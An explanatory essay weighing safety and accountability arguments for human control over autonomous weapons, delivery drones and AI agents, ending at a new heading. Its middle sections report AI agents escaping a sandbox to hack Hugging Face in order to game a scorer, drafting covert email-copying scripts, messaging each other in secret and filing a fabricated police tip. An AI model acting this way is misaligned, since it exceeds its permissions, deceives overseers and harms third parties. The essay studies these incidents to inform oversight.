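# Why humans should retain control over autonomous systems: the safety and accountability arguments

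## Autonomy, human control and the two reasons for it

An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a driverless taxi and a missile defence battery that picks its own targets. Governments, soldiers, engineers and philosophers have argued for well over a decade about how much control people should keep over such machines, and they often give two reasons for keeping it. The first is safety, because machines make errors that a person in control may catch. The second is accountability, because somebody ought to answer for the harm a machine does, and it seems unfair to ask that of people who had no control. The two reasons are easy to confuse because a single supervisor often serves both purposes, but they rest on different premises, so evidence that undermines one may not affect the other.

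### Autonomy as a function

The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense, which in 2012 described an autonomous weapon as one that, after somebody switches it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The department's 2023 revision keeps this definition but drops the word "human" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the revised text counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, as long as it can choose and attack targets without further input.

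The American test depends on the job the machine does, however simple its workings. The British Ministry of Defence was much stricter and reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, object that no existing or foreseeable weapon meets that standard, so adopting it would indefinitely postpone every ethical question about weapons already in service. Israel's Harpy munition, for instance, understands nothing, but it is autonomous by the American test because it can circle an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar and then attack it with no operator involved.

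The American test is broad. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, passes it, and arguably so does a landmine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow would limit it to weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. Amoroso and Tamburrini like the idea but note that nobody has a measure of "complex enough", so they treat the functional definition as necessary but not sufficient for the kind of autonomy that deserves worry.

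The same test works for civilian machines. Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone. An employee enters an address, and the drone picks its route, steers around cranes and power lines, and chooses where in the customer's garden to lower the parcel. Nobody approves these choices one by one, so the drone is autonomous. One person watches the flight on a screen and can order the drone to hover, turn back or land. How much control she has depends on what she can see, how quickly she has to act, and what the company decided before the drone took off.

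### Control during the flight and before it

A person *in the loop* must approve each action a machine takes. For example, a delivery drone shows its supervisor the spot it has chosen in a garden and waits for her approval before lowering the parcel. A person *on the loop* watches the machine and can intervene, so the drone lowers the parcel unless the supervisor stops it. If she is looking away, the drone keeps waiting when she is in the loop but lowers the parcel when she is on it.

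Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates a human in the loop with the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous", for a weapon that attacks only targets or target groups an operator has selected, and a human on the loop with its term "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. The article's example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, shows that hardware does little to determine which kind of control applies. The Altius can fly a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts that operator *in* the loop. An armed force could move from one arrangement to the other by changing its procedures. In targeting doctrine that it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon envisages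 a shift of this kind, from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

People also control machines before switching them on. The delivery company decides how to test its drones, which districts they may enter, in what wind they may fly and for how long. Military practice relies heavily on this kind of control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft faster than people could respond. Commanders set the rules of engagement, decide when to turn the system on, and monitor it so that they can turn it off, but they don't fire each shot themselves. Horowitz and Scharre consider even missiles that nobody can recall after launch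 to be under effective human control, because trained operators know how the missile will behave in a given environment and what its limits are.

The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, even without control during it. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may be true for fixed targets that planners know in advance, but not for a weapon that loiters. A mobile radar may be in open country when the Harpy takes off and beside a school when the Harpy finds it. The delivery drone has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a garden that was empty at take-off can have a child in it ten minutes later.

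### Three ways to answer for an accident

Early in the 2003 Iraq War, the American Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shot down two aircraft of the coalition it was protecting, killing the pilots. Horowitz and Scharre cite this as a real case in which a machine struck the wrong targets and it was unclear who should answer for it. People might want to know several different things about such an accident, and ordinary English uses the one word "responsibility" for all of them.

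A person is *morally responsible* for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise her for it. Philosophers usually require that she could influence the outcome (the control condition) and that she could foresee or understand it (the knowledge condition). A Patriot missile operator who ignored a clear sign that an aircraft was friendly would meet both conditions, but one who had seconds to decide and no reason to doubt the display might meet neither.

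*Accountability* means that someone has to tell investigators and the pilots' families what happened, and may face consequences such as losing a command. An officer can owe that explanation because of her post, even if nobody thinks she did anything wrong.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment. Strict liability applies without fault, so under a strict rule a state would owe the families money even if every soldier had behaved reasonably. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that strict liability does not fully solve the problem for war crimes. In their view, payment by a state repairs a loss, while criminal law condemns an act as wrong, which it can do only by punishing individuals who acted with intent or knowledge.

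### How "meaningful human control" entered the debate

The standard phrase for the kind of control worth having first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by a British campaign group on weapons law. The British government had assured parliament that its weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed the promise and pointed out how little it committed anyone to. Even a fully autonomous weapon has a human somewhere who sets some parameters of its mission, so a government could keep its word and still hand over every decision that mattered. The group therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements:

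- **Information.** The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon there.
- **Action.** A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the results.

Horowitz and Scharre give an example of human control that is not meaningful. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. She is in the loop in the strictest sense, since no shot happens without her, but she knows nothing about the target and so has no basis on which to refuse.

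By May 2014 "meaningful human control" was a major theme at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, but its meaning was already becoming unclear. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that people had begun to use the phrase without saying whether humans were supposed to control the weapon, its critical functions or the individual attack. Some definitions were precise but unworkable. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and Horowitz and Scharre replied that people have fought without that since at least the invention of the catapult. They proposed a looser standard in which operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful,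 and proper design, testing and training keep the weapon controllable.

Amoroso and Tamburrini suspect that the phrase spread partly because it was vague enough for governments that agreed on little else to endorse. It has since been applied to self-driving cars, surgical robots and AI in general, and philosophers have tried to define it by two conditions, tracking and tracing. Roughly, tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and tracing means that people can trace its conduct to someone who understands it. The weapons talks have moved more slowly. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two years working out an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

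### The two arguments, premise by premise

The safety argument runs as follows.

1. Autonomous systems sometimes act in harmful ways that the people who built and deployed them did not foresee.
2. A person who keeps control can notice some of these errors and correct or stop the machine in time.
3. That person's own mistakes and delays cause less harm than the interventions prevent.
4. People who deploy dangerous machines ought to take reasonable steps to reduce the harm.

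Therefore, people should keep control over autonomous systems.

Apart from the duty to reduce harm, the safety argument rests on claims about how machines and people in fact behave. These claims may hold for a parcel drone that can hover while its supervisor thinks, but fail for a missile defence system that has two seconds to respond. The argument therefore supports human control only where control works, and in whatever form works best. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that future weapons might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, since machines feel no fear or anger. If he is right, and human intervention would only make the machine's conduct worse, safety becomes a reason to keep people out.

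The accountability argument has a different shape.

1. When an autonomous system causes serious harm, some person ought to answer for it.
2. The machine cannot answer for it, because it is not a fitting target of blame or punishment.
3. It is fair to hold a person responsible only if that person could influence the outcome and could foresee or understand it.
4. If nobody keeps control over an autonomous system, it will cause some harms for which no person meets both conditions.

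Therefore, people should keep control over autonomous systems.

This argument does not assume that human control prevents accidents. Even if a drone fleet crashed half as often without its supervisor, the parents of a child injured in a crash would still want to know who was to blame. However, someone who thinks the decision to launch already makes the launcher responsible will reject the last premise. Someone who cares more about compensation than blame may accept all four premises but consider them unimportant, since strict liability can compensate victims whether or not the premises are true. The premises also do not show that the machine must be supervised, because refusing to deploy it would satisfy them just as well.

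Horowitz and Scharre reached a similar conclusion by asking what a control requirement would add for a weapon that already obeyed every law of war. They found three concerns in the literature. Two, accountability and moral responsibility, belong to the accountability argument. The third, controllability, belongs to the safety argument because a weapon that is lawful when it works can still malfunction and hit many wrong targets before anyone stops it.

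### What the human is there to do

Amoroso and Tamburrini translate the reasons for human control into three roles, all of which a person must fill for control over a weapon to be meaningful. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage. They argue that people and machines make different errors, so a machine with the better overall record can still make a disastrous mistake that a person would have caught. In adversarial tests, for example, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches, an error no soldier would make. As an *accountability attractor*, the human is someone the law can justly hold criminally responsible if the weapon's actions are unlawful. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent, rather than an artefact, makes decisions about people's lives, bodies and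 property.

The moral agency role rests on the dignity argument, which is a third reason for human control. Sparrow, building on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, holds that even in war we must acknowledge the people we kill as persons, and that a decision to kill has to be compatible with that relationship. When an autonomous weapon attacks, nobody decides that this particular person should die, and Sparrow finds this deeply disrespectful. His objection depends on neither safety nor accountability, since it would stand even if the weapon never erred and a general had agreed in advance to take all the blame. The philosopher Susanne Burri argues that a robot following its program no more disrespects its target than a lion disrespects its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she has reduced taking a life to checking whether the target is legitimate. Whoever is right, the argument has most force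 where a machine decides to kill, which the parcel drone does not do.

People also want human control for the sake of consent and institutional stability, which join safety, responsibility and dignity on the usual list of five purposes. Consent matters when the people affected by a decision should have a say in it, as when a prisoner wants to challenge the risk score behind a refusal of parole. Institutional stability depends on public trust, which the mere appearance of control can sometimes secure.

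Where the human should sit depends on the purpose of human control. For safety, the human should be wherever tests show that a person reduces harm, which might be the design office. For responsibility, the role must be clearly assigned to someone who knows enough to carry it. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a person at the last step before a death. Consent involves people outside the control room, such as the residents under the drone's route. If a company keeps a supervisor mainly to reassure those residents, she could do so from a screen with no working controls, as long as nobody found out.

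## Why the behaviour of autonomous systems cannot be fully predicted

The safety argument begins with the premise that autonomous systems sometimes do harm that the people who built and deployed them did not foresee. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, since the premise does not require machines to fail often, or more often than people do. It is harder to tell whether better engineering could prevent all such harm. If designers could list every error in advance, they could fix each one before release, and a human supervisor would have nothing left to catch.

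### Knowing what a system will do and knowing why

Engineers may not know what a machine will do, or they may know what it will do but not why. Suppose the parcel drone will not land on blue tarpaulins. After fifty trials, its engineers can predict this but may not know what causes it. By contrast, engineers know why the Harpy munition attacks, but at launch nobody knows which radar it will find.

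Safety depends partly on knowing why the drone behaves as it does. The engineers know how it responds to blue tarpaulins only because they happened to try some. Until they know what causes that response, they can't predict how the drone will respond to a blue swimming pool or a child in a blue coat.

Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a case that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. One of the company's AI agents (systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision of each) had drafted scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. OpenAI suspected a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but said it was "uncertain". Because it could only guess at the cause, it had little basis for predicting what else the same training might produce. Not knowing why a system acted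 or what it might do next also makes it harder for anyone to meet the knowledge condition for moral responsibility.

### Where the surprises come from

Designers can test a machine only in conditions that they think of and can reproduce. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had gone to Iraq to face heavy missile attacks, and they operated with considerable autonomy because missiles leave little time to think. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the first 30 days of the war brought nine ballistic missile attacks that the Patriots might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. Even if the batteries had mistaken only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, they would have raised about 41 false alarms in a month with nine real attacks. A test with mostly missiles in the air would hardly have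 revealed the problem. When a Patriot hit a British Tornado jet, other things had also gone wrong at the same time. The signal that should have identified the jet as friendly failed, and the Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

Machine learning makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. In a conventional program, somebody wrote each rule, and after an accident an engineer can look for the line responsible. Training a neural network instead adjusts a huge number of numerical values until the network's outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high score, and a person who reads those values will not find a rule among them. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) pointed out that even the operators of such systems do not fully understand the logic the systems have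 learned, and that nobody could formally prove how one would behave.

A trained model may also carry a habit into situations where nobody wanted it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company trained some agents to work together on shared tasks. It later discovered rare cases in which agents that were supposed to work alone had found ways to exchange messages. Based on a review of records of what the agents had done, OpenAI believes that they generalised from the cooperative training.

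Autonomous systems that work well on their own may behave badly when they interact. In a stock market, one trading program may sell because the price is falling, which pushes the price down further and triggers sales by other programs, all faster than a person can follow. UNIDIR cites such "flash crashes" as the reason some experts worry about similar chain reactions between autonomous weapons. Enemies also make weapons harder to predict by jamming signals, setting out decoys and looking for conditions that the designers failed to test. A commander may not want his own weapons to be too predictable, because an enemy who can predict their behaviour can counter them.

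Designers rarely manage to specify everything they want from a system. OpenAI describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and collected the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Written instructions can also leave gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Haiku 4.5 could invent sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. According to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, one page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. They did not forbid submitting forms in general, so the model made up a witness account and sent it to the police, which a human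 employee with the same instructions would have known not to do.

### What a clean test record shows

Since nobody can prove how a learned system will behave, developers rely on testing, and statistics sets a limit on what they can learn from it. Suppose the drone company makes *n* test deliveries without an accident. Suppose also that every flight has the same chance *p* of an accident, whatever happened on the others. The chance of a spotless record is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The company can rule out any value of *p* so high that a spotless record would have been very unlikely, and statisticians usually take "very unlikely" to mean a chance below 5%. The highest accident rate that the company cannot rule out is therefore the solution of

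(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 accidents per 1,000 flights. If it plans 100,000 deliveries a year, it has not yet ruled out about 300 accidents a year.

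In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. The fatality rate on American roads in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive that many miles without a death to support the claim that its fatality rate is no higher. Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles autonomously between 2009 and 2015. The times in the table assume 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

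| Kind of failure | Miles to show a rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failures occur in the test | Miles to show a rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, if failures do occur |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

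The figures in the middle column are minimums. By Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, a single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Testing can therefore show a good deal about frequent, minor failures but much less about rare, terrible ones, which give people the strongest reason to want a human in control.

A larger fleet of ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on public roads has in effect already released them. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommend simulations, pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in, and they expect some uncertainty to remain even then.

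The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same throughout the test, but a software update can change it. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death but receives new driving software halfway, each version has only about 138 million miles behind it. That supports only the claim that the death rate is at most about 2.2 per 100 million miles, twice the human figure. The old miles may still count if the change was small, but even a small change to a learned system can have effects that are hard to trace, so the case for counting them depends more on the engineers' understanding of the software than on the miles driven.

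Test results are weaker evidence of how a system will behave when conditions change. A car's clean record in dry, sunny weather is poor evidence of how it will drive in snow, and a thousand flights over one suburb in calm weather are closer to one repeated test than to a thousand independent tests. Testing is harder for weapons developers because peacetime gives them no equivalent of ordinary traffic. UNIDIR noted that Google had tested its cars over more than two million kilometres of real roads and still wanted considerably more testing. It found it hard to imagine comparable testing for weapons that choose targets by machine learning.

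### Whether accidents are normal

Researchers who study disasters disagree about whether good management can make up for this uncertainty. The pessimists follow the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because the systems are *complex* and *tightly coupled*. Complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see or expect. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between the parts, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

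The two features also need opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot who understand the system and can improvise, while tight coupling requires central authority because small mishaps can escalate quickly. Perrow's followers do not believe that an organisation can fully provide both. They also distrust back-up devices, because adding parts creates more ways for parts to interact. According to *Machine Failing*, an article on software in military accidents, the United States began to prepare retaliation for a Soviet nuclear attack in 1979 because training data had entered its warning computers at the same time as a brief circuit failure. Each fault was unremarkable, but few people would have thought to plan for both happening at once.

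Supporters of the rival view, *high-reliability theory*, point to aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, where dangerous technology causes fewer accidents than one might expect. They credit constant training, a preoccupation with possible failures, respect for experienced operators, and authority that can move between the centre and the front line as needed. They also think duplication makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts, whereas Perrow's followers believe back-ups make systems less reliable.

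Both theories have weaknesses. Normal accident theory treats accidents as inevitable but does not predict how often they happen, so a long safe period does not refute it, and an accident every thousand years might be acceptable. High-reliability theory assumes that safety comes first. UNIDIR's counterexample is a commander who orders radio silence to surprise the enemy, even though this prevents an operator from monitoring an autonomous weapon and shutting it down. UNIDIR also doubts that a good safety culture among operators can do as much when the machine acts largely out of their sight. The organisations with high-reliability records have many skilled people who notice small problems early, and autonomy removes some of those people. Whether a human supervisor can restore some of the slack depends on how well and how fast she can intervene.

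*Machine Failing* argues that both theories begin their analysis too late, after an armed force has started using the system. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. The system had been running for so long that its timing had lost precision. The failure surprised the soldiers, but specialists already knew about the fault and had written a correction. They gave it low priority because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for long periods without a restart. When "nobody foresaw" a harm, it may therefore have been impossible to foresee, or somebody may have known about the danger and failed to pass on a warning or take it seriously.

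### What AI developers failed to foresee in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models when agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the behaviour as unintended. It did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the research institute METR found roughly 700 agents had taken part, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two.

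Even the purpose of the attack would have been hard to guess. The research groups METR and Redwood Research told Forlini that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their test without solving the problems properly. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. But OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to pass, and the break-in did not improve their results. A designer who had listed in advance the actions that would raise an agent's score would not have included this one.

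There have been similar cases. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 test runs in July, but no resulting harm. By October, OpenAI's public list had 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, but the company identified or published them only months later, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*.

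These figures do not show how often products fail in ordinary use. The British testers switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and OpenAI's agents worked with reduced safeguards on problems that may have had no solution. More encouragingly, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack after identifying the target as a real organisation, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*, although Anthropic wanted more tests before drawing conclusions.

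A critic might object that OpenAI should have foreseen the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams noticed related behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the later response did not know how significant it was. California sued the company in November. According to Volny.centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and had internally acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

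The objection has force. The July incident looks more like Dhahran than like a complete surprise, because engineers had known about reward hacking for at least a decade. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* even calls it predictable that an agent given a goal, tools and access will sometimes do something nobody intended. But someone who expects misconduct still does not know which company the agents will attack, when, or how many will join in. The developers could have foreseen the type of failure and taken better precautions, but the evidence does not suggest that they could have foreseen this particular one. That is enough for the safety argument, because a supervisor has to deal with particular failures. Developers who cite unpredictability as an excuse have a weaker case, however, because the type of failure was foreseeable.

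### Whether risk rises with autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face go further than the first premise, claiming that risk increases as people cede more control to an AI agent. They place AI systems on five levels. At the first, a program only displays what a model produces. At the second, the model chooses between paths through the program. At the third, it selects tools and decides how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides how many steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

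Their safety and security argument depends on this last step. At the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block all communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create processes outside the guardrails, because people set guardrails only for actions they have thought of. The researchers therefore recommend against building fully autonomous agents and prefer semi-autonomous ones, which leave people some control.

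To reach this view, they collected statements about agents from research, marketing and news, sorted them under fourteen values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and considered how rising autonomy would affect each value. They did not measure accident rates, and they also found that some benefits grow with autonomy. Their analysis makes it plausible that autonomy creates more ways for things to go wrong, but total harm also depends on how likely and how severe each failure is, and on how much harm people caused doing the same job. A system's level of autonomy also doesn't determine how much damage it can do. A model that only decides which emergency calls to answer first is near the bottom of the scale, yet a mistake could kill someone, while an agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer is at the top and can do little damage. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm,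 told ITPro that the risk rises dramatically when a user gives an agent a long, difficult task and walks away. That risk depends as much on the task and the supervision as on the agent.

People who favour bounded autonomy reply that nobody has to predict everything a machine will do if they can predict the limits of what it can do. Horowitz and Scharre reasoned similarly about missiles that nobody can recall after launch. The drone company can fence its drones out of certain districts, cap their speed and limit each flight to twenty minutes. It then knows a good deal about the worst case without knowing what route a drone will take. After the July incident, several American banks similarly restricted which systems their AI agents can reach, which credentials they hold and how long they may keep working, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass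 safety safeguards* (2026).

Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", so both sides want limits, but they disagree about how far anyone can trust those limits to hold. Limits on a machine with a fixed repertoire, such as the parcel drone, can be trusted quite far. A fence is simpler than the software it contains, so engineers can test it more thoroughly, and the drone does not search for gaps. OpenAI's isolated test environment was also meant to contain its agents, but they found a way out while trying to complete their task. Past tests are weaker evidence about a barrier of that kind, because a more capable agent may try something that no earlier agent tried.

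## When a human check reduces harm and when it adds harm

The safety argument for human control assumes that a supervisor can catch some of a machine's unforeseen errors in time, and that her interventions prevent more harm than her own mistakes and delays cause. Either assumption can fail even if the supervisor is competent and attentive, so a machine that makes unforeseen errors may still be safer without supervision.

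### The break-even point

Suppose the delivery company's drones choose a bad place for a parcel with probability *p*. The supervisor catches a bad choice with probability *d*, and she wrongly overrides a good choice with probability *f*. A wrong override counts as an error too. With her in place, the errors that remain are the bad choices she misses and the good choices she spoils, so the error rate is

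*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If both kinds of error cost the same, she helps only when she removes more errors than she adds, which means that *pd* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* > *f*/(*d* + *f*).

In an invented example, she catches 60% of bad choices and wrongly overrides one good choice in 200, so *d* is 0.6, *f* is 0.005, and the threshold is about 0.83%. The table compares 10,000 deliveries by an older drone, whose error rate is above that threshold, with 10,000 by a newer drone, whose error rate is below it.

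| | Older drone (*p* = 2%) | Newer drone (*p* = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without a supervisor | 200 | 10 |
| Bad choices the supervisor misses | 80 | 4 |
| Good choices she overrides | 49 | 50 |
| Errors with a supervisor | 129 (1.29%) | 54 (0.54%) |

The same woman, checking equally well, cuts the older drone's errors by a third but makes the newer drone's errors five times as common. This is because the better drone makes fewer bad choices for her to catch, but about as many good ones for her to wrongly overrule.

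The two kinds of error seldom do equal harm. If a missed machine error can injure somebody and a wrong override only makes a parcel late, the first might do 100 times as much harm. The supervisor then helps whenever *p* exceeds *f*/(100*d* + *f*), which is about 0.008%. Counting a late parcel as one unit of harm, she cuts the newer drone's total from 1,000 units to 450, even though the number of mistakes rises from 10 to 54. If *n* deliveries pass without an error, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. It would therefore need about 36,000 error-free deliveries to claim, with that confidence, that she was doing more harm than good.

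In missile defence, a wrong override may do more harm than a missed machine error, because a crew member who wrongly blocks a launch may lose the ship. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 7.7%. Someone with identical skills could therefore reduce harm over suburban gardens but add to it in a ship's defences.

### Failures that arrive together

This calculation counts average errors and treats each one as a separate event. Suppose a thousand drones fly every day and each has a one in a thousand chance of crashing that day. If the crashes are independent, about one drone crashes a day, and grounding the fleet afterwards prevents very few further crashes. Now suppose the drones share a software flaw that brings them all down on one day in a thousand. The average is still one crash a day, but the crashes all come on the same day, and a person who grounds the fleet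 after the tenth prevents the other 990.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for an American think tank, Scharre (2016) argues for keeping a human as a fail-safe, largely because of such shared failures. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worries about the damage a failing weapon could do before somebody corrects it. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once, whereas a flaw in one weapon is probably present in every copy.

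Scharre shows what a human adds by comparing weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Suppose the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones. A homing missile fired at a known radar can do limited damage, because it flies for only about four and a half minutes and searches a small area. The Harpy searches a much larger area, so it is more likely to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one because it destroys itself in the attack. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking friendly radars until it ran out of ammunition. If that drone had to send a controller an image of each target and wait for approval, the first wrong attack might still happen, but the controller could refuse the rest. In Perrow's terms, the controller loosens the coupling between one failure and the next.

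Scharre compares this person to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, and Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* proposes "human circuit breakers" for weapons. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes, in a crash that automated trading at least made worse. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast. But these breakers trip automatically, and people decide what to do once trading has stopped, so the comparison supports having a reliable stop more than it supports having a human trigger it.

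Scharre's main military example, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, gives his case mixed support. The system classified a British Tornado as a missile, and the operator accepted this and authorised the shot. The army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Nine days later a battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, and the operator brought the system to "ready". He had forgotten or did not know that it was in automatic mode, so it fired and hit an American F/A-18. Scharre argues that a Patriot with no human able to halt it would have shot down more aircraft, since the conditions behind the first accident would probably have recurred. That is plausible, but human control prevented neither shootdown, and the operator's mistake about the mode contributed to the second.

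### Shared errors, short deadlines and irreversible acts

How much a supervisor helps depends on how well she catches the errors her machine actually makes. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that people and machines make different errors, which would make people good at catching machines' errors. But a supervisor who has only the machine's data may make the same mistakes. Suppose three quarters of the drone's bad choices come from misleading camera images, such as a pond cover that looks like paving. If the supervisor catches 10% of those and 90% of the others, she catches 30% overall, and the break-even point at equal costs roughly doubles, to 1.6%. In that case, adding a camera angle might help more than adding a supervisor.

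A person with no better sensors than a machine can still catch its errors by using knowledge the machine does not take into account. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report the attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead because he reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack, so the incident does not prove that he prevented a war.

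Petrov's reasoning took time, which many supervisors do not have. Scharre says a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at highway speed only an illusion of control. More time doesn't always help. The operators at Three Mile Island took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open, because its indicator light had also failed.

Scharre also cites chess, where teams of people and computers played better than either did alone. But he notes in a footnote that when players have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected this time limit to grow as computers improved, until humans added nothing no matter how long they had. Chess may be a poor guide to war, because everything that matters in chess is on the board and a player has no use for outside knowledge like Petrov's. Where a task resembles chess,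 though, the advantage of a mixed team may be temporary.

Handing control to a person can also turn a small fault into a disaster. In 2009, ice disabled the airspeed indicators on Air France Flight 447, so the autopilot switched off and the pilots had to take control. The plane was flying normally, and the pilots correctly identified the instrument failure within eleven seconds. They then made a series of errors that stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Scharre blames these errors partly on poor displays and on automation the pilots did not understand.

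The value of an intervention also depends on whether anyone can reverse its effects. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an American crew was using a bomb's onboard camera to steer it towards coordinates that headquarters had supplied for a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the bomb into an empty field. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and no identifiable radar. If he had been wrong, the air force would have lost one bomb and could have attacked again, but nobody could have undone the destruction of the church. The delivery company can create a similar imbalance by giving its supervisor a button that makes the drone hover while she looks again, so that a wrong override delays the drone by only a few seconds. Airline pilots don't have this option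 because an airliner can't hover.

### Whether machines could behave better than soldiers

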